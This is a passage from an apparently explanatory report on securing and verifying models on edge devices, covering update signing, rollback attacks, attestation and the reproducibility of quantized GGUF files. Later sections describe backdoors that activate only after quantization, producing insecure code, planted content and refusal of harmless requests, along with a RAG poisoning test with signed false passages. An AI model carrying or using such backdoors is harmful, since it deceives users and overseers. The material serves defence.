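| Signature bundle | It arrives with the model | The camera has nothing to check |
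| Clock | A battery-backed clock, or a signed message that gives the time | The camera cannot tell whether a record has expired |
| Last accepted version | The camera stores it after each update | The camera accepts an older release |

An ordinary signature check uses neither the clock nor the version number, so a designer can easily forget them. With keyless signing, the camera checks that the time in the log entry falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, so the result is correct even if the camera's own clock is set to 1970.

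A new camera has no previously accepted version to compare against, so it might accept any outdated release as its first. Uptane, an update standard for vehicles, addresses this problem by requiring the manufacturer to install recent update records, the current time and the unit's own keys in advance.

### When the clock, a key or the root is out of date

According to Uptane (2021), a device whose clock is too far ahead treats valid update records as expired and cannot update. If the clock is too far behind, an attacker can feed the device old records that it should refuse. Uptane suggests using a time server. The device sends the server a token that it has never used before, and the server signs a reply containing the token and the time. The device can reject an old reply because it contains a different token.

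A camera with no network cannot get the time from a time server. A technician could bring a signed date on a memory stick, which at least shows that the true date is no earlier than that. Checking the version number also works without a clock. As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out, a device can use this check to refuse anything older than its recorded version, but not to detect that somebody is withholding newer releases.

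Revoked keys are a worse problem offline because a device keeps trusting a key until it receives the revocation. Suppose a thief copies the company's signing key in March and the company revokes it in April. A camera that receives no updates until September will trust the stolen key until then. The company can shorten that period by sending revocations more often, but cannot eliminate it.

Revocation can also stop cameras that have a legitimate model. If every camera checks its model at each start, and the company revokes the key that signed that model, the whole fleet may stop working at the next restart. The company should therefore sign the current model again with the new key and deliver the new signature (a small file) together with the revocation. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to revoke, but if somebody hijacks the signing account, the cameras still need a list of hashes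 to reject or a higher minimum version.

The trusted root, a numbered file that lists the trusted keys, can expire too. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, sets out what a device should do. A camera that has spent three years in a warehouse may hold version 3 when the current version is 6. It fetches versions 4, 5 and 6 in turn, and accepts each one only if it is signed with enough of the previous version's keys and enough of the new version's keys. The camera checks the expiry date of only the newest version it can find. If that version has expired, the camera stops the update and reports a possible attack.

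TUF governs updates, and the manufacturer decides whether a device should keep working when its root file expires. An inspection camera should probably keep using its current model, since an expired root is not evidence against files the camera has already verified. At a site without a network, the memory stick must contain every intermediate root file, or a camera that missed one cannot catch up.

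### How separate keys and counters prevent rollback

Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides signing among four roles to limit the damage from one stolen key.

| Role | What it signs | Where its key should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline |
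| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot | Online, so that software can sign a fresh copy regularly |

Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date. The version number lets a device refuse old files. The expiry date guards against a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps showing the device the same old files so that it never learns of an update.

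Somebody has to keep signing new timestamps even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it addresses a narrow threat. The objection seems weak for a connected fleet, where a scheduled job can do the signing, but stronger for an isolated factory, where each new timestamp may require a technician's visit.

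Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers, and uses two repositories. People manage the Image repository and sign its lists of approved files with offline keys. The Director repository is automated. It selects the files each computer should install and signs those instructions with online keys. In the basic arrangement, a computer installs a file only if both repositories have signed matching information about it.

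An attacker who takes over the Director still cannot approve a malicious file, but could order units to install an old file that the Image repository approved. Uptane therefore recommends giving each file a release counter, which increases with every new version, and a list of compatible hardware. The camera company could use the hardware list to keep a model for its newest camera off older cameras with less memory.

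Uptane also lets weak processors do a partial check, which covers only the Director's list of files and so doesn't protect against a hijacked Director. A camera that can run a 3-billion-parameter model has more than enough computing power for the full check.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has a simpler design for small devices, SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), which describes each update in a manifest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that the IETF's requirements for this manifest include a sequence number that only goes up and allow an expiry time. The sequence number stops a rollback, but a device cannot detect a freeze without an expiry time or some other source of fresh information.

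### The camera fleet gets an update, then an attack

Suppose the cameras run model 4.1 and the company releases 4.2, which finds a type of hairline crack that 4.1 misses. Each camera has stored timestamp 310, snapshot 57 and targets list 41. The company publishes timestamp 311, snapshot 58 and targets list 42. A camera then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a newer root, finds none and confirms that its own has not expired.
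2. It downloads timestamp 311, checks the signature and the expiry date (seven days away), and learns the hash and version of the new snapshot.
3. It downloads snapshot 58, compares the hash, checks the signature and expiry date, and learns that the current targets list is 42.
4. It downloads targets list 42, repeats those checks, and reads the sizes and hashes of the model's files.
5. It downloads the model, hashes the files and compares the results with the list.
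6. It switches to model 4.2.

The camera stores each new record as soon as the record passes its checks. The model takes almost an hour to arrive over a slow connection, and a record could expire in that time. Under TUF, the device therefore saves the time when the update starts and uses it for every expiry check in that update.

Now suppose an intruder takes over the update server and wants the cameras to miss hairline cracks again. If the cameras checked only signatures, the intruder could send model 4.1 with its original signature, and every camera would install it. With TUF, the intruder could try these moves:

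- The intruder sends timestamp 310 again. The camera refuses it, because 310 is lower than 311.
- The intruder steals the timestamp key, which is online, and signs a timestamp 312 that points to snapshot 57. The camera refuses it, because it has already seen snapshot 58.
- The intruder keeps sending timestamp 311, to hide model 4.3 when it comes out. This works until the timestamp expires after seven days.

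Under TUF's order of steps, a device that receives the same timestamp again ends the update without an error, before checking the expiry date. The camera's software should therefore also check the expiry date of its stored copy.

An intruder with both the timestamp and snapshot keys could publish a snapshot numbered 1,000,000, so that every later release would look like a rollback. In TUF, this is called a fast-forward attack. To recover, the company publishes a new root with new keys for both roles, and the cameras then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot.

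These version numbers belong to the lists, not to the models. If targets list 42 still includes model 4.1, the old model remains approved, and a bug might cause the camera's software to select it. The company should remove old models from the list or give each model its own counter, as Uptane does.

If version 4.2 turns out to reject good parts, the company can go back to 4.1 by publishing its files again with a higher counter. The cameras then treat the old weights as a new release.

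A factory without a network needs a different schedule, because a seven-day timestamp would expire between visits. An Uptane proposal adds a signing role that approves sets of files for offline installation from a USB drive. Toradex, which makes computer modules for devices, has a product based on Uptane. Its *Secure offline updates overview* says that its "Lockbox" puts the files, the installation instructions and the signed records on a USB stick. The company still has to choose an expiry date. If it chooses six months, somebody could pass off a five-month-old stick as the latest one.

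### A test on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much these extra checks matter. They used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small four-core computer, and cut its software off from the network. The updates were "knowledge packs", which contained documents and a search index but no model weights. A language model on the device looked up passages in the pack and used them to answer questions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

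The main pack held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia-based articles, with a signed list of hashes. Checking the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds. Preparing the passages for search on the device took almost 29 minutes, a good reason to build packs on another machine.

The researchers then offered the device eleven packs and compared two verifiers. The simple verifier accepted a signature from any key on its list and compared the hashes. The layered one also checked the version number, the expiry date, whether the company had revoked the key, and whether the pack was compatible with the installed search software.

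| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Refused |
| Current version, issued again | Accepted | Refused |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Refused |
| Pack for different search software | Accepted | Refused |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Refused |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Refused |
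| Pack signed with an unknown key | Refused | Refused |
| Pack with an altered passage | Refused | Refused |
| Pack with an index from another build | Refused | Refused |
| Validly signed pack with false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

The simple verifier accepted six of the nine update attacks, while the layered one rejected all nine. The extra checks added about 0.02 milliseconds, so performance is no reason to omit them.

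The first version of the researchers' program accepted a pack that was signed with a revoked key but named the current one. The program verified the signature with any key it knew, then checked whether the key named in the pack had been revoked, so an attacker could still use a revoked key. The researchers found the mistake during review and repeated the tests. The camera company could easily make the same mistake and should include this case in its own tests.

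The last row of the table shows the most worrying result. The researchers picked 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed a new pack containing all 150. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and answered one some other way. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed every check on whether the retrieved passages were relevant and supported the answer, because the false passages did support it.

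The drop to zero is a limited result, because the attack targeted those 30 questions and the false passages amounted to about 16% of the original collection. A careful editor might also have spotted them. The problem is probably worse for model weights, since nobody can check 3 billion numbers by eye.

The version-check results depend on conditions that the researchers did not test. For example, an attacker must be unable to reset the stored version number, and the device must load exactly the bytes it checked. Both authors work for a company that develops software in this area, though they have published their code and data.

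### When to check, and how long hashing takes

The camera should run the complete check, including the expiry date, when it installs an update. At each start, it should check the signature, hashes and version again, because somebody may have altered its storage while it was off. It should not enforce the expiry date at startup, because a factory that missed one delivery of updates would then lose its inspection system.

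Checking a model at every load also catches changes made since the device last started. A camera usually loads its model once and keeps it in memory, so checking at every load is the same as checking at startup. The two differ on a gateway that switches between models during the day. Gan and Ghodsi favour a check before every use, because insiders can tamper with a model that was fine when it arrived.

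Thistle, a commercial vendor, recommends in *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* that a device verify each model file at every startup. Thistle's signatures cover the file's hash and the time of signing, but the post describes no version counter, so a device that relied on this check alone would accept an older model with a valid signature.

The cost depends mainly on how fast the camera can read its storage and hash data. Suppose it reads 100 MB per second and hashes 400 MB per second:

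reading: 2,000 MB ÷ 100 MB/s = 20 s

hashing: 2,000 MB ÷ 400 MB/s = 5 s

Loading the model takes 20 seconds without hashing. As with a download, hashing the data as the camera reads it adds almost no time, while a separate pass adds about 20 seconds. An old processor that hashes only 50 MB per second takes 40 seconds to hash the model, which doubles the loading time even in a single pass. These delays are tolerable for a camera that restarts once a month, but a nuisance on a production line that restarts its cameras at every shift.

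The Raspberry Pi's 4.4 milliseconds cannot replace this estimate, because the pack was already in memory and was probably only about 5 MB. At the same rate, 2 GB would take about two seconds, plus the time to read it from storage.

Measurements on larger computers also suggest that hashing a model takes seconds. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, 2 GB would take about 6 seconds. The processor was a 64-core workstation chip, but ordinary hashing works through a file in sequence and gains little from extra cores.

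The Sentry system splits the model into blocks and hashes them in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Its fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The largest gain was with SHA3, a newer hash function. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller because modern processors have special instructions for it. The GPUs were workstation and data-centre models, including one with 48 GB of memory, so the results do not show how fast a camera's chip could hash a model. One of Sentry's methods also makes a second copy of the model in memory, and few cameras would have room for it.

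There is little reason to do this for a 2 GB model. Sentry's block-by-block hash also differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the company would have to sign a second value.

A more practical risk, on both small devices and servers, is that an attacker alters the model after it is checked but before it is used. Many programs save memory by reading parts of a model from storage only when they need them, so a part could change after the camera has hashed the whole file. The camera can avoid this by loading the full model into memory and hashing that copy. Alternatively, it can use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a read-only disk whenever a program reads it, using a tree of hashes like Rekor's.

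### Secure boot

Secure boot keeps an attacker from replacing the program that does these checks. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* that it starts with code in the chip's read-only memory, which relies on keys in write-once fuses. That code checks the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it. If this chain of checks includes the program that verifies the model, a contractor who rewrites the camera's storage can stop the camera but cannot make it run altered software.

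The last accepted version number needs protection too. If it is stored in an ordinary file, the contractor can restore a complete image of last year's storage, including the old model, signature and version number. These all match, so the device accepts the old model, and secure boot accepts the image because the software is genuine. The company should keep the number in a counter on the chip that can only go up, or in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot write to.

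### Proving to someone else what a camera runs

Remote attestation lets the factory check what software a camera is running, which secure boot does not. The factory's computer sends the camera a fresh random number. A protected part of the camera's processor hashes the installed software and signs the hash together with the number, using a key that belongs to that camera. The factory's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. An isolated site can do the same with a laptop on the local network.

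A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. Many small devices use Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a Secure World for keys and sensitive code and a Normal World for everything else. Software in the Normal World cannot read or change the Secure World's memory.

Attestation shows which software is on the device, but a compromised camera could still invent its results afterwards. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that also proves that a particular result came from a particular model. The system isolates the inference program from the rest of the Normal World, runs it without interruption, and has the Secure World sign the result along with the identity of the program and model. The proof does not include the photograph, so a factory could show it to a customer without revealing the part in it.

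On a microcontroller running at 110 MHz, VECODI increased the inference time of a 76 KB image classifier by 0.07%, from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds. The researchers exclude the 230 milliseconds it took to sign the result, because a comparable system would have to sign its results too. For a company that signs nothing today, the total increase is about 20%.

VECODI in its current form would not suit the inspection cameras. Their model is about 26,000 times the size of the one VECODI was tested with. A device running VECODI also cannot respond to other events during inference, which might be unacceptable for a camera that has to stop a conveyor belt.

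Vandenberghe and colleagues ran the whole model inside the TEE on a larger device, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin. The device can verify the signature and decrypt the model there without a network. They report that inference took about 6% longer than with the same runtime outside the TEE. That runtime is slow, though, and inference took about twice as long as with ordinary software on the same device. The model also could not use the device's GPU, and there was too little memory to load a 15 MB program.

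For now, the camera company would do better to run its model in the Normal World and use the TEE for the device's key, the version number and attestation. The factory could then learn which model each camera had loaded, though it would have no proof of each result.

Both research teams exclude invasive physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that the chip skips a check, or working out a key from small changes in the power the chip uses. This is a serious gap for a camera that a contractor can unscrew and take home. Giving every camera its own key limits the damage, because a thief who extracts a key can impersonate only the camera it came from.

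## Does a signature on the original weights cover the compressed model a device runs?

A signature on the original weights does not cover the compressed model. The laboratory's signature covers the base model's files, and the camera company's signature on its fine-tuned model covers a 6 GB file. The cameras run a compressed 2 GB file with a different hash, so neither signature applies to it. The company signs the 2 GB file separately, which tells a customer who released it. The customer still has to trust the company's claim that the file came from the 6 GB model and that nobody added anything during compression.

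Small hardware usually runs quantized model files. Turing Pi, which sells boards for small computers, benchmarked four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a low-power RK3588 chip, and all 16 combinations it tested used quantized weights. It ran them with llama.cpp, which is also the usual tool for converting models to the GGUF format.

### How quantization rewrites the weights

A quantization tool divides the weights into blocks. It stores a few shared values for each block and only a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. A 4-bit code can have 16 values, from 0 to 15.

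Suppose the smallest weight in a block is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. The tool can divide that range into 15 equal steps of 0.05 (the block's scale) and round every weight to the nearest step:

| Original weight | Code | Weight the camera computes with |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 |

AMD's *Bridge from Quark to llama.cpp* describes a GGUF format of this kind, Q4_1, in which 32 weights share one scale and one minimum. Each weight takes 4 bits and each shared value takes 16, so a block needs 32 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. A newer format, Q4_K, groups 256 weights into a superblock. In Modular's *block_Q4_K* layout, a superblock takes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

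Publishers often mix formats within one model. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running models cheaply, describes a growing practice of giving sensitive parts more bits than the rest. Mixing formats this way produces averages like the cameras' "little over five" bits.

In Q4_K and similar formats, the tool tries several candidate scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest rounding error, rather than calculating the scale directly from the smallest and largest weights. This search causes most of the difficulty in checking a conversion.

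### Five inputs and one output

In October 2026, Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai studied how far outsiders can check such conversions, in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They treat the conversion as a function T that turns the original weights W into the quantized file Q:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other files; build environment)

| Input | What it is | For the cameras |
|---|---|---|
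| W | The full-precision weights that go into the tool | The fine-tuned 6 GB model |
| Recipe | The format of each tensor (a tensor is one table of weights within the model) | Mostly 4 bits, with more for sensitive tensors |
| Calibration data | Statistics on which weights matter most, from running the model on sample text | A small file called an importance matrix, or imatrix |
| Other files | The tokenizer, prompt template and metadata | The text that frames each request |
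| Build environment | The tool's release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | llama.cpp as compiled on the company's build server |

A signature on W fixes only the first of these inputs. Two honest people can start from the same signed weights and produce different files, so a user cannot tell from the signature which Q to accept. The hashes of W and Q do not help either, because no calculation on them can show whether Q was made from W.

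Signing Q has the opposite weakness, because a third party can add a backdoor during the conversion and still sign the result validly. The model's maker usually doesn't do the conversion, but IBM converts its own Granite models with *gguf*, a public pipeline that lists the llama.cpp release used for many of them. IBM could therefore vouch for both the original and the converted model, but outsiders would still have to trust that it ran the conversion properly.

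Tying Q to W without that trust requires re-derivation, which means repeating the conversion and comparing the results bit for bit. The idea comes from reproducible builds, a movement in ordinary software whose members recompile published source code and check that they get the published program. Liu and Tsai cite a reproducibility rate of over 96% for packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution.

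Much of the variation between ordinary builds comes from details such as timestamps and folder names, which a tool can strip out before comparing the builds. Quantized models are harder to compare because the weights themselves differ.

### What 198 popular repositories record

Liu and Tsai define an Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

IVR = files an outsider can re-derive bit for bit ÷ files examined

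In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each repository, choosing the popular Q4_K_M version if available, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, where GGUF keeps its metadata. A file passed if an outsider could obtain the weights and any calibration file, and if the publisher had recorded the tool's version and the build environment.

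| What the publishers provide | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any calibration file, from the repository or the base model it names | 148 |
| The same, but with the full-precision file in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, in the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build | 0 |
| Everything on the checklist | 0 |

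The IVR was therefore 0 out of 198, a result the file format made almost inevitable. ggml's *gguf.md*, the GGUF specification, has standard fields for the model's author, the person who quantized it, and the names and addresses of its parent models, but none for the compiler or the build settings. The `general.quantization_version` field records the version of the quantization format, not the release of the tool. The fields for parent models hold only text that anyone can type, and none holds a hash.

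The specification lets publishers record more. Communities can add their own fields under a prefix, and ggml may adopt the popular ones as standard. Publishers leave these records out by habit and could add them without a new format.

Liu and Tsai also checked whether publishers had put the information in their model cards. They assigned one AI agent to each of 12 cards and told it to refute the "not verifiable" label by finding an exact tool version, build flags or any detail of the environment. None succeeded, although one card did give some of its build flags. The agents could see the label, which may have biased them. A text search of all 198 cards is better evidence. It found the 19 cards that state a llama.cpp release, 18 of which came from two publishers' standard templates. Sixty cards named hardware platforms, but only for running the model.

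The figure of 148 is generous. If the camera company published its 2 GB file and named `open-base-3b` as the base model, the file would count as having an obtainable source because the laboratory's weights are public, even though the real source is the company's unpublished fine-tuned version. The stricter count of 111 avoids this problem.

An outsider can sometimes reproduce a file without a record of its environment by guessing the environment and checking whether the hashes match. This worked for three files in the sample, so the reproduction rate with guessing is at least 3 in 198, but the actual rate is unknown.

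### Rebuilding eight published files

For their trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from the sample, all published by bartowski and containing versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. Each repository had a full-precision file, a calibration file and a card naming the llama.cpp release. They tried to rebuild two quantized files from each, one at about 4 bits (Q4_K_M) and one at 8 bits (Q8_0).

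| What the rebuilder used | Files that matched (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Only what the card and repository disclose, with the tool's standard recipe | 1 |
| The publisher's recipe, on an Arm computer with default compiler settings | 2 |
| The publisher's recipe, on an Arm computer with one floating-point setting changed | 5 |
| The publisher's recipe, on an x86 computer (the type in most PCs and servers), where the default already has the same effect | 7 |

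Surprisingly, the label "Q4_K_M" did not specify the recipe the publisher had used. The publisher had departed from the standard Q4_K_M recipe in dozens of tensors, keeping some at full precision and storing others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. The rebuilders could read these choices from the published file, which lists the format of every tensor. They then tried to rebuild all 23 available quantized versions of the smallest model, and every one matched once they had the recipe, whereas none had matched from the label alone.

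An IBM Granite model behaved the same way. In its 4-bit version, 263 of 363 tensors matched with the standard recipe, and all 363 matched with the publisher's recipe.

The eighth file, the 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, never matched. It was made with an older llama.cpp release, which tailored the program to the processor it was compiled on. The researchers tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, and the best matched 170 of the 339 tensors. They also rebuilt a 1.5-billion-parameter model made with the same release four times and got three different results, none of which matched the published file. If a publisher did not record the build environment for an older file, it may no longer be possible to prove that the file came from the original weights.

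These matches cover only the weights. The tool writes the calibration file's local path into the metadata, so the hash of the complete file can differ if two people's folders have different names. A verifier also has to compare the prompt template and the tokenizer, which GGUF stores in the same file.

A quantized GGUF is also two conversions away from the laboratory's files. Under Qwen's documented process, users first convert the original model to a full-precision GGUF and then quantize that. An OMS signature from the laboratory would usually cover the original files, before either step. Liu and Tsai repeated the first conversion for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the publisher's file exactly, which is encouraging, but the result covers only one model.

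The trial was small. Every repository came from one publisher, who discloses more than most, and every model except Granite belongs to the Qwen family. The result of seven out of eight shows that re-derivation can work, but is not an estimate of how often it would.

### Why a compiler setting changes the bytes

The floating-point setting applies to sums of the form a × b + c. A processor can compute such a sum in two steps, rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors can also do it in one step, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once.

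When each rounding keeps three significant digits, computing 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 in two steps rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51, and subtracting 1.51 leaves 0. Computing it in one step rounds only the final result, which is 0.0029.

Real processors keep many more digits, so the discrepancy is normally tiny. But the quantization tool uses such sums to choose between candidate scales. When two candidates are almost equally good, even a tiny discrepancy can change which one the tool keeps, and a different scale changes some of the block's codes too.

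Whether these sums are fused, a step called contraction, depends on the compiler. In recent llama.cpp releases, the quantization code fuses them by default on Arm computers but not on ordinary x86 ones. An engineer at the camera company who converts the model on an Apple laptop could therefore get a different hash than the build server does, even though the inputs are the same and both machines are working correctly.

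Liu and Tsai confirmed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four formats. Repeating a conversion on one machine always gave the same file. Three of the four formats differed between the two types of machine; only Q8_0, which has no scale search, matched. When they compiled the tool with contraction switched off (`-ffp-contract=off`), all four formats matched.

Switching it off has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the measurement's uncertainty. The researchers tested one model in one format on one body of text, so a cautious company would repeat the comparison on its own task.

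The developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages conversions so that others can repeat them, had already found the cause and proposed the fix to llama.cpp in July 2026. As of September, llama.cpp had not adopted it. The build flags that IBM lists for compiling llama.cpp by hand also leave contraction at the compiler's default, but they specify the processor type, which removes the problem that stopped the rebuilders with the older release.

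### Why the calibration file has to come from the publisher

In principle, a verifier could recompute the calibration file too. Liu and Tsai tried this for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, using the same llama.cpp release and a copy of the sample text with the same hash as the publisher's. The new file had the right structure, with 186 entries and the correct token counts, but none of the entries had values identical to the published ones. The typical difference was about 0.0055%.

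Switching off contraction made no difference here. The publisher probably computed the statistics on hardware the researchers did not test, perhaps a graphics processor.

The recomputed calibration file differed by only 0.0055%, but quantizing with it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and record its hash. This lets a verifier repeat the conversion, but it doesn't show that the file is benign. A dishonest converter could choose the file's statistics to suit some purpose, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the result.

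### Why "close enough" is not good enough

If conversions made without tampering differ slightly, a verifier may want to accept any file that is close to their own conversion. An IETF draft on attesting AI models allows for this check by recording how much error to tolerate in each layer.

It is hard to decide how closely two conversions must match. Liu and Tsai compared untampered conversions from different environments and found that between 0.018% and 0.19% of the weights differed by more than a set amount, depending on the environments. A verifier who does not know the publisher's environment has to allow for the largest share. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in this format, an attacker could use that allowance to make about 2 million small random edits. If the verifier knows the environment but can't recreate it, the attacker could make about 200,000.

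Random edits at that level may do little harm, but an attacker would choose edits deliberately. The researchers also made a small, deliberate edit that changed the model's answer on two test prompts, and it passed all three of their statistical checks. They present the statistics as a measurement rather than a defence, which seems right. Exact matching leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit.

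### Why checking a sample saves little

A verifier could also try to save work by repeating the conversion for only some blocks, chosen at random. If a file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them and the verifier checks k, the probability of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered block.

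Take N = 1,000,000 and m = 100. If the verifier checks 30,000 blocks, each altered block has a 97% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 100 escape is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, so the verifier detects the attack about 95% of the time. With fewer altered blocks, the work grows quickly:

| Altered blocks | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 30,000 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
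| 1 | 950,000 |

If only one block is altered, the formula reduces to P = k/N, so a 95% chance of detecting the change requires checking 95% of the file. Sampling is least effective against small, targeted edits, which should concern a verifier most.

It also saves less than it appears to, because to check even one block, the verifier needs the original weights for that block and proof that they are genuine. An ordinary hash covers a whole file, so for the cameras the verifier would have to download all 6 GB anyway. They might as well then repeat the whole conversion, which llama.cpp does on an ordinary processor.

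### A signed list of inputs and a public log of rebuilds

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. For the cameras it might look like this, with invented field names and hashes:

```
{
  "output":         "b6c3...",
  "source_weights": "3d90...",
  "recipe":         "4d1a...",
  "calibration":    "a90f...",
  "other_files":    ["51d0...", "e27b...", "08fa..."],
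  "environment": {
    "tool": "llama.cpp b10448",
    "architecture": "x86-64",
    "contraction": "off"
  }
}
```

Independent rebuilders would fetch these inputs, repeat the conversion and publish a signed record of whether their output matched in an append-only log like Sigstore's Rekor. Users would look up the results instead of repeating the conversion themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if the conversion has only one correct output.

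Most of the parts exist already. In-toto statements can carry the manifest, and ggufpacker publishes records of matching rebuilds for files it has packaged. SLSA build records have optional fields that could hold the calibration file's hash and the environment. The IETF draft includes a hash of the conversion tool, but this only identifies the program and doesn't describe how to compile an equivalent one, so it is of little use to someone rebuilding the file on a different type of machine.

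The scheme suits public models better than the camera company's. Outsiders can't rebuild the 2 GB file unless the company gives them its fine-tuned weights, which it may consider a trade secret. It could share them with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. At the least, it could run every conversion on two separately managed machines and release a file only if the hashes match, so an intruder would need to control both.

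Neither arrangement helps if the attacker has compromised the official release of llama.cpp. Everyone who downloads that release would get the same wrong file, and the hashes would match. A rebuilder who compiles the tool from reviewed source code is more likely to notice.

The evidence also covers only llama.cpp's conversion on CPUs. Other widely used methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest running the conversion inside a TEE, which can sign a statement that an approved tool processed the recorded inputs, but they leave the details to later work.

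### Original weights that misbehave only after quantization

Re-derivation gives no protection if the attacker prepared the original weights. A model can behave normally at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the conversion, so everyone who repeats it gets a matching result.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated a backdoor in image classifiers that works far more often after the model is quantized. The backdoor made a model assign marked pictures to a class of the attacker's choice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it worked on 9% to 29% of marked pictures at full precision and on 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantization. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall, so a routine test would have missed the backdoor.

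*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, using three language models and nine of the format's data types. Between the full-precision and quantized versions, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of planted content by 85.0 points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by 30.1 points. Liu and Tsai did not get a working attack when they tried the published method on a much smaller model, but they call that run preliminary, and it is weak evidence against the original result.

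According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), such an attack succeeds when the user tests the model at full precision and quantizes it afterwards, the bad behaviour looks like an ordinary weakness, and the usual quality scores stay acceptable. The camera company would meet these conditions if it tested only its 6 GB model. If the quantized model missed one kind of crack, it would seem only slightly worse, which is the expected result of compression.

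An outside attacker does not know which quantization method the company will use and has to target common defaults. An unusual method might spoil the attack, but the company shouldn't count on that, because nine data types have already been shown to be vulnerable. Someone at the company or one of its suppliers could also know the exact method in advance.

The full-precision model still behaves benignly, so a defender can use it as a reference. *ReQOR* (2026) compares its internal computations with those of the quantized model on harmless requests, then repairs the changes that quantization caused. The defender doesn't need to know which attack to look for.

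Other defences round some of the weights differently from the standard tool, so the result no longer matches an exact rebuild, as Liu and Tsai point out. A publisher who wants both protections would have to record the defence in the recipe, in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The camera company can take a simpler precaution now by running the 6 GB and 2 GB versions on the same photographs and comparing their answers one by one. Quantization always changes some answers, so a few differences are not proof of a problem. If the differences cluster around one type of part or crack, an engineer should find out why before the file goes to 10,000 cameras.

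## Can anyone verify that a model was trained on the data its maker names?

Repeating the conversion can show that the cameras' 2 GB file came from the 6 GB model, but not where the 6 GB model came from. Suppose the company's model card states that the 6 GB model is `open-base-3b` fine-tuned on 40,000 photographs of factory parts. A customer who doubts this would need to check whether the files the company keeps as its training photographs are the ones it named, whether it trained the model on them, and whether it trained the model on anything else.

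A signed hash of a dataset lets a customer check that the files match the ones the company signed, but not that the model was trained on them. The company could hash 40,000 photographs of factory parts, sign the result and then train on pictures from a competitor's website, and the signature would still verify. Ruling out other training data is the hardest part, because the customer has to exclude files they have never been shown. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this problem as a subject for future research.

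### Hashing and signing the dataset

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to sign datasets as well as models. It stores a digest with each data point, which suits training sets that mix files from several sources. If four factories supplied the photographs, each could sign its own set, and the training program could check every photograph as it loads.

One of Sentry's methods, lattice hashing, adds up the digests of the individual files. If a factory withdraws a photograph, the company can subtract that photograph's digest from the total without rehashing the other 39,999. Because the digests are long and cryptographic, finding a different set of files with the same total is a hard mathematical problem, whereas a plain sum of bytes would be easy to forge.

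Sentry authenticated datasets on a graphics processor up to 180 times as fast as a baseline did on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not a good reason to leave a dataset unsigned. However, Sentry depends on the signers being honest, and it protects whoever runs the training program. A customer who did not observe the training learns only that the company signed a set of photographs that has a particular hash.

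### Signed logs of the training run

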